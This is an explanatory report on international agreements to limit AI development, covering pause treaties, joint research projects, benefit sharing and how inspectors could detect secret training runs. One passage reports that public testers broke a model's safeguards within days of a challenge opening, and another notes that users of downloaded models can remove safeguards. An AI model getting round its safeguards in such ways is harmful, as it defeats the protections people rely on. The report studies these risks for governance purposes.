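An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body handling daily work. The head of that body could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve any monitored run in writing before it began.

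This arrangement protects China and the United States from being outvoted, but it also lets each block surprise visits to suspected sites on its own territory, because those visits need the council's consensus. The draft partly compensates by letting both governments rely on their own spies and giving them everything the technical body learns, but a government whose request for a visit was blocked would still have to check the site from outside.

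Taiwan's chip factories pose a diplomatic problem because China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario about how to avoid the bad ending of its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The group's *AI 2040* announcement presents the new scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can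 delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the project, calls a joint system of AI regulation the linchpin of the plan. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that this would let both countries take the time to become confident in their AI systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Each country declares its compute. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, governments fix the total amount of compute and companies can trade their shares of it. The plan also calls for "radical transparency" about how companies train their models. Enforcement relies on what *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", a threat to destroy chips rather than cities.

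According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment by the planned restart. But the plan does not aim for a permanent pause. The summary gives two reasons: such a pause would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in a more hostile world, and the longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret. Both reasons also count against the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

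Critics of Plan A think it is more developed technically than politically. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan contains only half of a deal, because it explains how to make compute visible but lacks procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because two governments that can see all of each other's chips may still disagree about whether a model is safe enough to train, and someone must have the authority to lift a pause that is meant to end in 2040.

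In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman adds that the plan requires countries to declare about 99 percent of the world's AI compute and fit it with monitoring equipment, although many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. He doubts that monitoring can replace trust, since each side would still have to trust the other's declarations and the people who settle disputes. The United States would also need the Senate's consent to a treaty, and a later president might view the agreement differently.

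### What AI companies asked for in 2026

Some AI companies have begun to ask for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry did not need a general slowdown.

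The same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks.

The US response was largely negative. By 14 September, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Two weeks later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

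Beijing agreed to a dialogue and incident channel in September, but neither puts a limit on development. If Amodei is right that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, a pause of more than a few months requires China to slow down too.

### How an agreement would end

A temporary limit on AI development needs terms for ending it. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that set criteria for achieving its purpose and dissolving. Their exit terms mostly regulate how a single country may leave. This omission is a serious problem for a pause that should end once AI is safe, though it hardly matters for a ban on biological weapons, which its members intend to be permanent.

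He imagines ending a compute cap in steps, each of which raises the cap when the parties have met a condition. A good condition should measure whether the risks have really fallen ("accuracy"), leave no doubt about whether the parties have met it ("verifiability"), respect each government's freedom to decide, and resemble something that has worked before. He ranks these in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the governments involved fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. His grades show that no condition does well on all four:

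| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events let a country leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

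Interested parties could manipulate several of these conditions. If the cap lasted for a fixed period, companies could prepare to race as soon as it ended. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident. If the cap could be lifted only after a particular country joined the global project, that country could keep it in place by staying out.

Readiness is the most accurate condition, but experts do not yet agree on how to test it. Finke considers asking an expert council to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might reject an estimate that weighed the dangers differently than they do. A narrower test might require a capable model to resist every attempt to make it produce harmful output. In one experiment he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on a model and no one broke through in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public,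 several people did so within five days.

Finke therefore recommends imposing the cap first and settling the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. These conditions would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Finke models the proposal on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which also began with research, but here the restrictions would already be in force.

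A government that wants to race can therefore reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the five years to run out without breaking the agreement. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide instead if unanimity looks unlikely. But the United States and China would surely both insist on belonging to that subset, so the problem would remain between the two countries that matter most.

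### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a country leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He wants members to be free to respond if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and begins building a data centre for them, before that country catches up. The fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while the outsider finished building.

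Four months is a fairly short notice period for withdrawal. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had shorter ones. The right length will change if companies learn to build faster or if members can reliably track chips everywhere. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows both the purpose and the danger of such a clause. The United States withdrew in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which had signed the treaty. Russia, the only other major party, had not caused the supposed emergency but still lost the treaty's protection. In an AI agreement, a short notice period would protect members against outsiders but would give them less warning when another member leaves. If the United States announced that it was leaving,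 China would have four months to decide whether to race, negotiate or attack.

### Is a pause worth its price?

Scher and colleagues base their case on the size of the risk. They consider a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and note that many experts put the danger at around that level. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave lower numbers, and all of these estimates are opinions about an unprecedented event.

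Even if a race to develop advanced AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce that risk. Suppose a pause lowers the risk to 6 percent if it holds, but raises it to 12 percent if it collapses and the race restarts among angrier rivals. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if it has more than a one in three chance of holding, so a weak agreement could be more dangerous than none.

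The benefits lost to a pause depend mostly on how long it lasts. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using current models, and developers could still build specialised AI for tasks such as drug discovery and weather research. But a general slowdown would postpone cures and economic growth, and Finke assumes that signatory governments would expect that growth to be substantial. Kokotajlo presents his plan as compatible with growth, telling Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance.

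A low cap would also set the United States back more than China, because it would erase the American lead in models, as Scher and colleagues admit. The United States would keep some advantage, since it would still have far more chips to run whatever models the cap allowed. Chinese negotiators might then ask for limits on running AI as well, or for an end to the export controls.

### Outsiders and the use of force

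A pause also has to cover countries that never agreed to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, encouraged by access to AI infrastructure and the threat of sanctions.

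Even if China signed, the agreement might not work inside the country. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that a similar treaty proposed by the campaign group ControlAI relies on unrealistic assumptions about a one-party state. The MIRI draft has the same weakness where it depends on whistleblowers. A Chinese engineer would need considerable courage to report a secret military project, even with a promise of asylum.

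The draft's most dangerous provision lets a member use force if there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member must normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, keep the attack proportionate and publicly explain what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. This gives members a legal right to carry out the kind of attack that MAIM threatens, but with more rules than MAIM has.

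A powerful state could still abuse that right to cripple a competitor. The council would review each attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, which a smaller country could not do. A country outside the agreement would not have promised to accept an attack, so it might well retaliate.

Governments would also gain powers to track researchers and monitor computers, which they could misuse at home. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That reply is convincing only if superintelligence is fairly close, because if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

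### What governments could lose by waiting

Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that if governments compromise by waiting for clearer evidence before they pause AI development, a pause may no longer be possible by then. He describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could undo each one.

Four of them are reversible, including the lobbying power of AI companies and a rival's refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody tracks and society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining five are almost impossible to undo. For example, nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm. Algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of three to 60 each year. At the highest estimate, a developer would need only a tenth of the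 compute for the same ability after about seven months.

Training a dangerous model is another step that governments could hardly reverse. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest published models take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive, and no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor far smaller computers and what people do with them.

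Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, and he concludes that governments should act early. But an unknown deadline can justify a pause at any time, including far too soon. His argument better supports cheap preparations, which make up most of his recommendations. Governments could register existing chips, require new ones to report their location, fund research on monitoring, and make companies disclose dangerous capabilities. The United States and China could also tell each other where their main data centres are, though after the Baruch Plan's failure neither should expect the other to go first.

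Barnett also proposes that customers rent chips in large, visible data centres instead of buying their own, but the American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals by Chinese companies.

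## Joint research projects and shared benefits

Limiting AI development would require countries to give something up, so some proposals offer them something in return, by having governments build AI together or share what it produces. People often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the name for at least three different plans: a pooled laboratory for safety research, a regional effort to catch up with the leaders, and a single world project with a monopoly on the most dangerous work. In a 2023 course project, *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, Wright complained that it was often unclear whether such plans were meant to make AI safer or more capable.

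### How CERN works

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do physics on a scale that none of them could afford alone. It has about two dozen members, nearly all of them European, which pay roughly in proportion to national income. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, each member sends two delegates, one representing its government and one its scientists, but has a single vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

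Open results suit particle physics because findings such as the mass of the Higgs boson have no military use, but publishing a better way to train AI would help every rival that read about it. Equal votes would also be hard to keep, since a majority of small countries could vote to release a model that the United States considered dangerous. CERN can suspend a country's observer status, as it did with Russia's in March 2022, without losing much, but a country expelled from an AI project would keep whatever its scientists had learned.

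CERN's pooled money and shared equipment are easier to replicate for AI. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade building CERN's largest accelerator, but Chatham House expects a joint AI data centre to grow much faster because its chips come in standard units.

### A laboratory for safety research

The least ambitious plan is a laboratory that studies AI safety without building frontier models. It would produce tests, auditing tools and datasets that companies have little commercial reason to supply, and it would give computing power to researchers from countries with little of it.

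Such a laboratory would need access to the companies' best models and training data, or it would study systems that the companies had already replaced. But each copy that leaves a company is another that someone could steal. Chatham House also notes a concern that safety researchers might learn less if they work far from the engineers who build the models. Research on how models work internally may not need the newest ones, so a laboratory could begin with that.

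Safety research can itself be dual-use. For example, researchers might find a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, which would be easier to understand. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) warn in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that someone could apply the method to the largest models and make them far more capable. The laboratory would therefore have to withhold some results, even from its own members.

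This plan requires neither the United States nor China to stop anything, so it is the easiest to start but also the least useful against a race. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a small improvement in safety could raise the total risk by encouraging states to deploy stronger systems.

### A European competitor

The European plan is much larger. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want Europe to have its own frontier models, for the sake of its economy and security as well as safety. They advise that the laboratory run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, rather than copy the American companies.

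A 2024 estimate put the cost of one proposed joint project at €31.5 billion over three years. About €13 billion would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, and €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff. The chips would sit on at most five campuses, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data quickly.

That budget looks small today. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and the plan's 470 megawatts of computing equipment is less than half of what a gigawatt-scale site needs. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) replies that DeepSeek succeeded with relatively few resources, so the richest competitor doesn't always win. This is true, but DeepSeek's founder said his company's main problem was a shortage of chips.

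Petropoulos and colleagues also propose replacing CERN's openness with levels of access. Universities and companies would share the more open work, while in-house teams would handle sensitive research. Final control would stay with the member countries, which at first would be EU states and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later without access to the most sensitive technology.

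A joint European project would affect relations between the great powers mainly by adding another competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually makes a race more dangerous, though a team far behind the leader changes little. If the project succeeded, European governments would also have a frontier laboratory to protect, and so a new reason to oppose limits on training.

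### One project and a ban on all others

The third plan would end the race by merging the competitors. Ian Hogarth, an AI investor who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, proposed it in a Financial Times essay, which Longreads summarises in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). Experts would develop AGI under supervision in a highly secure facility, which he metaphorically called an "Island". Building AGI anywhere else would be illegal, and no system could leave the Island for commercial use until it was provably safe.

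Hausenloy and his co-authors worked out a similar idea in more detail. Their consortium, MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to train models with more than a set amount of computation. They suggest a limit of 10^24 calculations, the same number the MIRI draft treaty later used. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that did not join or broke the rules. Other organisations could still develop specialised AI, such as systems for reading medical scans.

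MAGIC would first build models about as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and move on to stronger ones only if it succeeded. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its staff would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet. They could go to prison for leaks, and could not take similar jobs after leaving.

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers a coalition of companies and countries that starts small and grows. It would secure its chips and data centres first, then agree on how to make AI safe, and only then combine its work on capabilities. The order matters because the project would be an attractive target for theft if it pooled everyone's best methods before it could protect them.

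### What a monopoly would remove from the race

If the leading competitors all worked on one project and nobody else was close to matching it, the pressure to cut precautions would disappear, and the project could stop for six months without a rival catching up. It could still fail through error, and nobody outside would have a comparable system to check its work against.

A merger that leaves out China would, like chip controls, widen the American lead, but China might see it as a bid for dominance. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race would then become safer only if the lead grew proportionally more than enmity did.

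Supporters also disagree about how a joint project should use a lead. MAGIC would use it to go slowly from the start. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would first fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets far enough ahead to pause later. The proposal accepts that this might bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over its development. But if a rival saw only the acceleration, it would have little reason to wait for the pause.

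### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

The United States would have to close or take over the leading projects of its own companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to do this, since it lets the government control the distribution of materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. At least one company head is sympathetic to working together. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he answered "I think so" and described his old hope that scientists would collaborate as AGI approached. But President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes American membership in a world project unlikely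 for now.

China would have to stop its own frontier training and trust a facility that American staff helped to run. Each government would want the other to close its projects first, as Washington and Moscow disagreed about the order of concessions in 1946. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, but they imagine that the United States and a few other countries would begin with national bans, which could then become a treaty.

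The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread nuclear plants over many countries so that nobody could seize them all. That protection works poorly for AI, because whoever copies the model has all of it. Hausenloy and colleagues would choose a neutral site such as Singapore, but Singapore could not stop a great power determined to take the model.

### Who would control the project and its models

A successful monopoly would hold extraordinary power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice after a large enough intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Secrecy adds to this danger because MAGIC's strict rules, which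 would keep out thieves, could also keep the public from learning that officials were misusing the model. Brundage therefore wants strong protection for whistleblowers and opposes more secrecy than security requires.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives the most detailed proposal for who would control a joint project. The project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52 percent of the votes, so it could take ordinary decisions alone and block any proposal. Major decisions, such as what goals to give a model or whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. China could join later but would not be a founder, because the United States would presumably not accept it as one.

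Two technical measures are meant to keep the United States from taking over the project. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of an encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt the model unless six founders agreed. But half the data centres would be on American soil, so the United States would have the most time and opportunity to defeat these measures. A shutdown switch also doesn't erase a copy that someone has already made.

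The voting rules imitate those of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. It had also promised to renegotiate, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40 percent. Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology.

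However, the United States needed other countries to build, or at least permit, ground stations, and satellites did not give it lasting power over its partners. The draft treaty for an AGI project would replace its interim rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the United States might no longer need its partners, so its promise to renegotiate would be least reliable when they most needed it. Partners would do better to settle the permanent rules while the project still depended on their chips and engineers.

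### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

Countries that give up their own frontier projects will want something in return, just as Non-Proliferation Treaty members that give up the bomb keep access to civilian nuclear technology. Under Forethought's proposal, non-members that stop frontier training would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the project's equity and a commitment that it would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

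These benefits differ in how easily the giver can take them back and how much danger they spread:

| Benefit | Can the giver stop it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes | Customers may train their own models on its answers |
| A copy of the model | No | Users can remove safeguards |
| Computing time in a monitored data centre | Yes | Customers may train something forbidden |
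| Chips to keep | Only future supplies | The owner may use them in secret |
| Revenue | Yes | The money may pay for a rival project |
| Scientific results, such as a new drug | No | Some biological findings could help make weapons |

Hausenloy and colleagues would share scientific results first, which costs almost nothing. Brundage would distribute smaller versions of the project's models around the world. That would spread the benefits widely, but if users could download the models, the project would first have to be sure they were safe no matter who used them. Remote access is safer but not risk-free, because distillation has already helped Chinese companies catch up.

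Money is the safest benefit to share, but it might not be enough for a great power. Forethought would reserve 10 percent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year in profit, a country of ten million people would receive roughly $325 million, and China about $9 billion. The money could matter a great deal to a poor country, but $9 billion would hardly persuade China to give up a technology it expected to decide the balance of power. China would therefore care more about its security and its say in the project.

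Any of these offers also has to be believable. Suppose a country values its own AI project at 20, and the leading state offers it benefits worth 50 after AGI arrives. If the country sees only a 30 percent chance that the leader will deliver, the offer is worth 15 and it refuses. If the leader instead hands over 10 now and promises 40 later, the offer is worth 22 and the country accepts, although the total is the same. The early benefit could be a data centre on the country's soil. But the leader couldn't take this hardware back, and the country could use it to cheat, which is a reason to install monitoring before the chips arrive.

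### Whether a joint project distracts from inspection

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI see a CERN for AI as a distraction. In their view, the bottleneck is enforcement and political will, not research. Governments are likely to fund a new laboratory that trails the leading companies and does little for safety. A joint project would help most if it required companies to pause and merge, but that is much harder than creating an inspectorate. Ministers may prefer to open a laboratory, because it costs them only money, and then feel they have dealt with the problem.

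This objection is strong against the European plan if the plan is meant to make the world safer, but weaker against a safety laboratory, which could develop the tests and tamper-proof equipment that inspectors need. Chatham House expects a joint institution to complement treaties and certification bodies, and Hausenloy and colleagues likewise expect an auditing mechanism to complement MAGIC. Sharing benefits can also help, since a country that rents computing time in a monitored data centre has a reason to let the monitors in.

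A monopoly would still need inspection, however, because its members would have to know that nobody was training a forbidden model elsewhere. Governments that want a single project would have to build much of the inspection system first, while a safety laboratory could start without one.

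## Verification and the time left to respond

Any agreement that limits AI, from a cap on training to a single joint project, needs a way to detect cheating early enough for other states to respond. Some detection methods already exist, and others are only designs. The time to respond also changes while the agreement is in force, because chips and algorithms keep improving.

### What inspectors have to check

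Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations. States, or the companies in them, report which large data centres they have and what they use them for. Inspectors then have four questions to answer:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Does anyone have large numbers of chips that they never declared?

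A cheater will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 20 percent at hidden ones, a sensible cheater will build a hidden site, and the system will have only about a 20 percent chance of catching it.

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to check. Training runs are harder, because inspectors need evidence from inside the data centre. The use of a finished model is harder still, because it takes so few chips. Baker and colleagues focus on work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they expect most of their methods to miss smaller projects.

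Research may be the hardest to check, because a small team can produce a better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible methods for finding secret projects, monitoring organisations that have declared high-risk work, checking what declared chips are doing, or stopping dangerous knowledge from spreading.

### Six layers, and which of them exist

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Any one of them could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, so a cheater would have to get past every layer in use.

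| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A chip runs only approved system software and records what it does | Some chips have basic versions, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables between chips compare the traffic with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how hard the chips worked, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | Needs research and a separate trusted cluster |
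| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations and receive protection | Available soon, but depends on how loyal the people involved are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Available soon, but people may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use, but hard for outsiders to confirm |

Satellite images and public records can supplement these layers. Technicians could add some versions of the network taps and sensors to existing chips, whereas built-in chip features might be of no use until insecure chips were replaced.

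*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. Inspections, power monitoring, customs data and cloud companies' billing records are available today. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. It was right 95 percent of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tried it on operators who disguise their work.

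Registering chips and checking their locations requires more engineering but no scientific breakthrough. A server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded request and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

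The methods that would help a treaty most are the least developed. They include tamper-resistant counters that record how many calculations a chip has done, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licence. Ansari expects the most important of these to take six to eight years or more, including the time for new chips to replace old ones. By then, chip production may be spread across more companies, which would make it harder for governments to require the new designs everywhere.

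These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they admit. But an agreement signed in the next few years would have to rely mainly on declarations, inspectors, power records and people willing to talk.

### Checking without seeing everything

Inspectors who learn too much can endanger the country they inspect, so Baker and colleagues look for ways to confirm a claim without revealing the model or data behind it. One way is to use a small computing cluster that both sides have secured. The developer puts its model and training records into the cluster, the inspectors add their tests, and the cluster outputs only a brief result, such as "pass".

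Inspectors could use such a cluster to repeat parts of a training run. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next, and compare the result with the developer's saved copy. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, repeating 20 of them would expose at least one false interval about 88 percent of the time. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a false record, which researchers have not yet shown for records that a state has carefully forged.

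*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method that uses hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, and finding other data that produces the same code is practically impossible. Inspectors record a hash and a time for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. If they later have doubts, the owner must show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. The method does not cover undeclared chips.

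The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted some of this technology in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. However, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips didn't yet work across many chips at once, according to the research Ansari reviewed. Frontier training uses thousands of these chips together.

Both sides must also trust the monitoring equipment itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware, point to suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A Chinese official would have similar doubts about an American monitoring chip. The two countries could design the chip together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could supply its own processor for a shared device, which would lock if the two processors produced different results.

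Aarne and Petrie would also test about one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. The chance of finding at least one tampered device would be only 1 percent if someone had tampered with ten, but 63 percent for 1,000 and almost certain for 10,000. Random testing therefore protects well against a large secret training run but poorly against theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

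For this reason, Ansari would not demand that monitoring chips be impossible to break. A state with a good laboratory can open and alter a single chip, but it could hardly do this to thousands without leaving traces. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory is more dangerous because every chip in the production run would have it.

### How long a hidden run takes

The time a secret training run takes depends on the number of chips and how much useful work each one does. Assume a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and need about 289 days to complete 10^26 operations. If we also assume that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, then a year later the same number of chips could achieve the same result in about 96 days.

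| Hidden chips | Approximate power | Time at first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 322 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |

An inspector who visits a suspicious site every six months would catch a 289-day training run in progress, but could miss a 96-day run. Unlike nuclear inspectors, AI inspectors would have to keep shortening their deadlines for detecting runs.

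Larger data centres are easier for outsiders to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but concealment will make sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

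Power records have similar limits. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

Counting chips is another way to look for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could account for all but roughly a million of the rest. Even if countries declared 99 percent of the world's AI compute, as Plan A requires, the remaining 1 percent could amount to about 200,000 of these chips, enough for two clusters that could each finish the run above in a month.

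A stricter limit on training is harder to verify, because a smaller site can break it. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest bans training above 10^24 operations and the most permissive ban it above 10^27. In 289 days, 100,000 chips could reach the higher limit and 100 chips the lower one. The lower limit keeps AI further from dangerous abilities, but enforcing it means finding sites as small as a single container, so it depends much more on a complete record of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a record to remain workable for new chips because so few factories make them.

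A cheater could also divide a training run among many small sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest abilities and can prepare defences before those abilities spread. If preparing defences takes longer than expected, states could also restrict chip production, at a high cost.

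### Missed violations and false alarms

A missed violation gives the cheater a secret lead. Fear of missed violations can also destabilise an agreement, since a government that doubts its inspectors may start its own secret project as insurance.

False alarms are another problem, and they increase with the number of sites inspected. If inspectors check 1,000 large data centres every month and wrongly flag 1 percent of them, they will have ten false alarms a month even if everyone complies. Extending the search to 20,000 smaller sites would add 200 more at the same error rate. Governments would probably learn to ignore most alarms, including real ones, or they might respond to a false one by restarting development or attacking.

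Using several verification methods helps, but the result depends on how inspectors combine them. Suppose two independent methods each detect 80 percent of violations and wrongly flag 1 percent of honest sites. If inspectors act when either method raises an alarm, they catch 96 percent of violations but flag about 2 percent of honest sites. If they wait for both, they catch only 64 percent of violations but flag just one honest site in 10,000. It therefore makes sense to let one alarm start an investigation and to require further evidence before any serious response.

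Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand closer checks, have the suspected cluster switched off for a time, and finally impose limited penalties. A temporary shutdown is especially useful because it stops the suspected run while the investigation continues, and the owner loses little if the alarm was false. However, it requires the owner's cooperation and is only possible at sites the inspectors have found.

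A government may also have had no part in a violation on its own territory. Baker and colleagues would require governments and cloud companies to report violations by others. A government that promptly reported a company's secret training run would look less like the company's accomplice.

An accused state may keep advancing its AI while it is being investigated, so how long an investigation can last depends on how much time other states have to respond.

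### Why a follower needs a year to close a six-month gap

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the response window during a pause by two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. At first, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

If only the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower closes about 70 percent of the gap in the first six months and catches up after 12.

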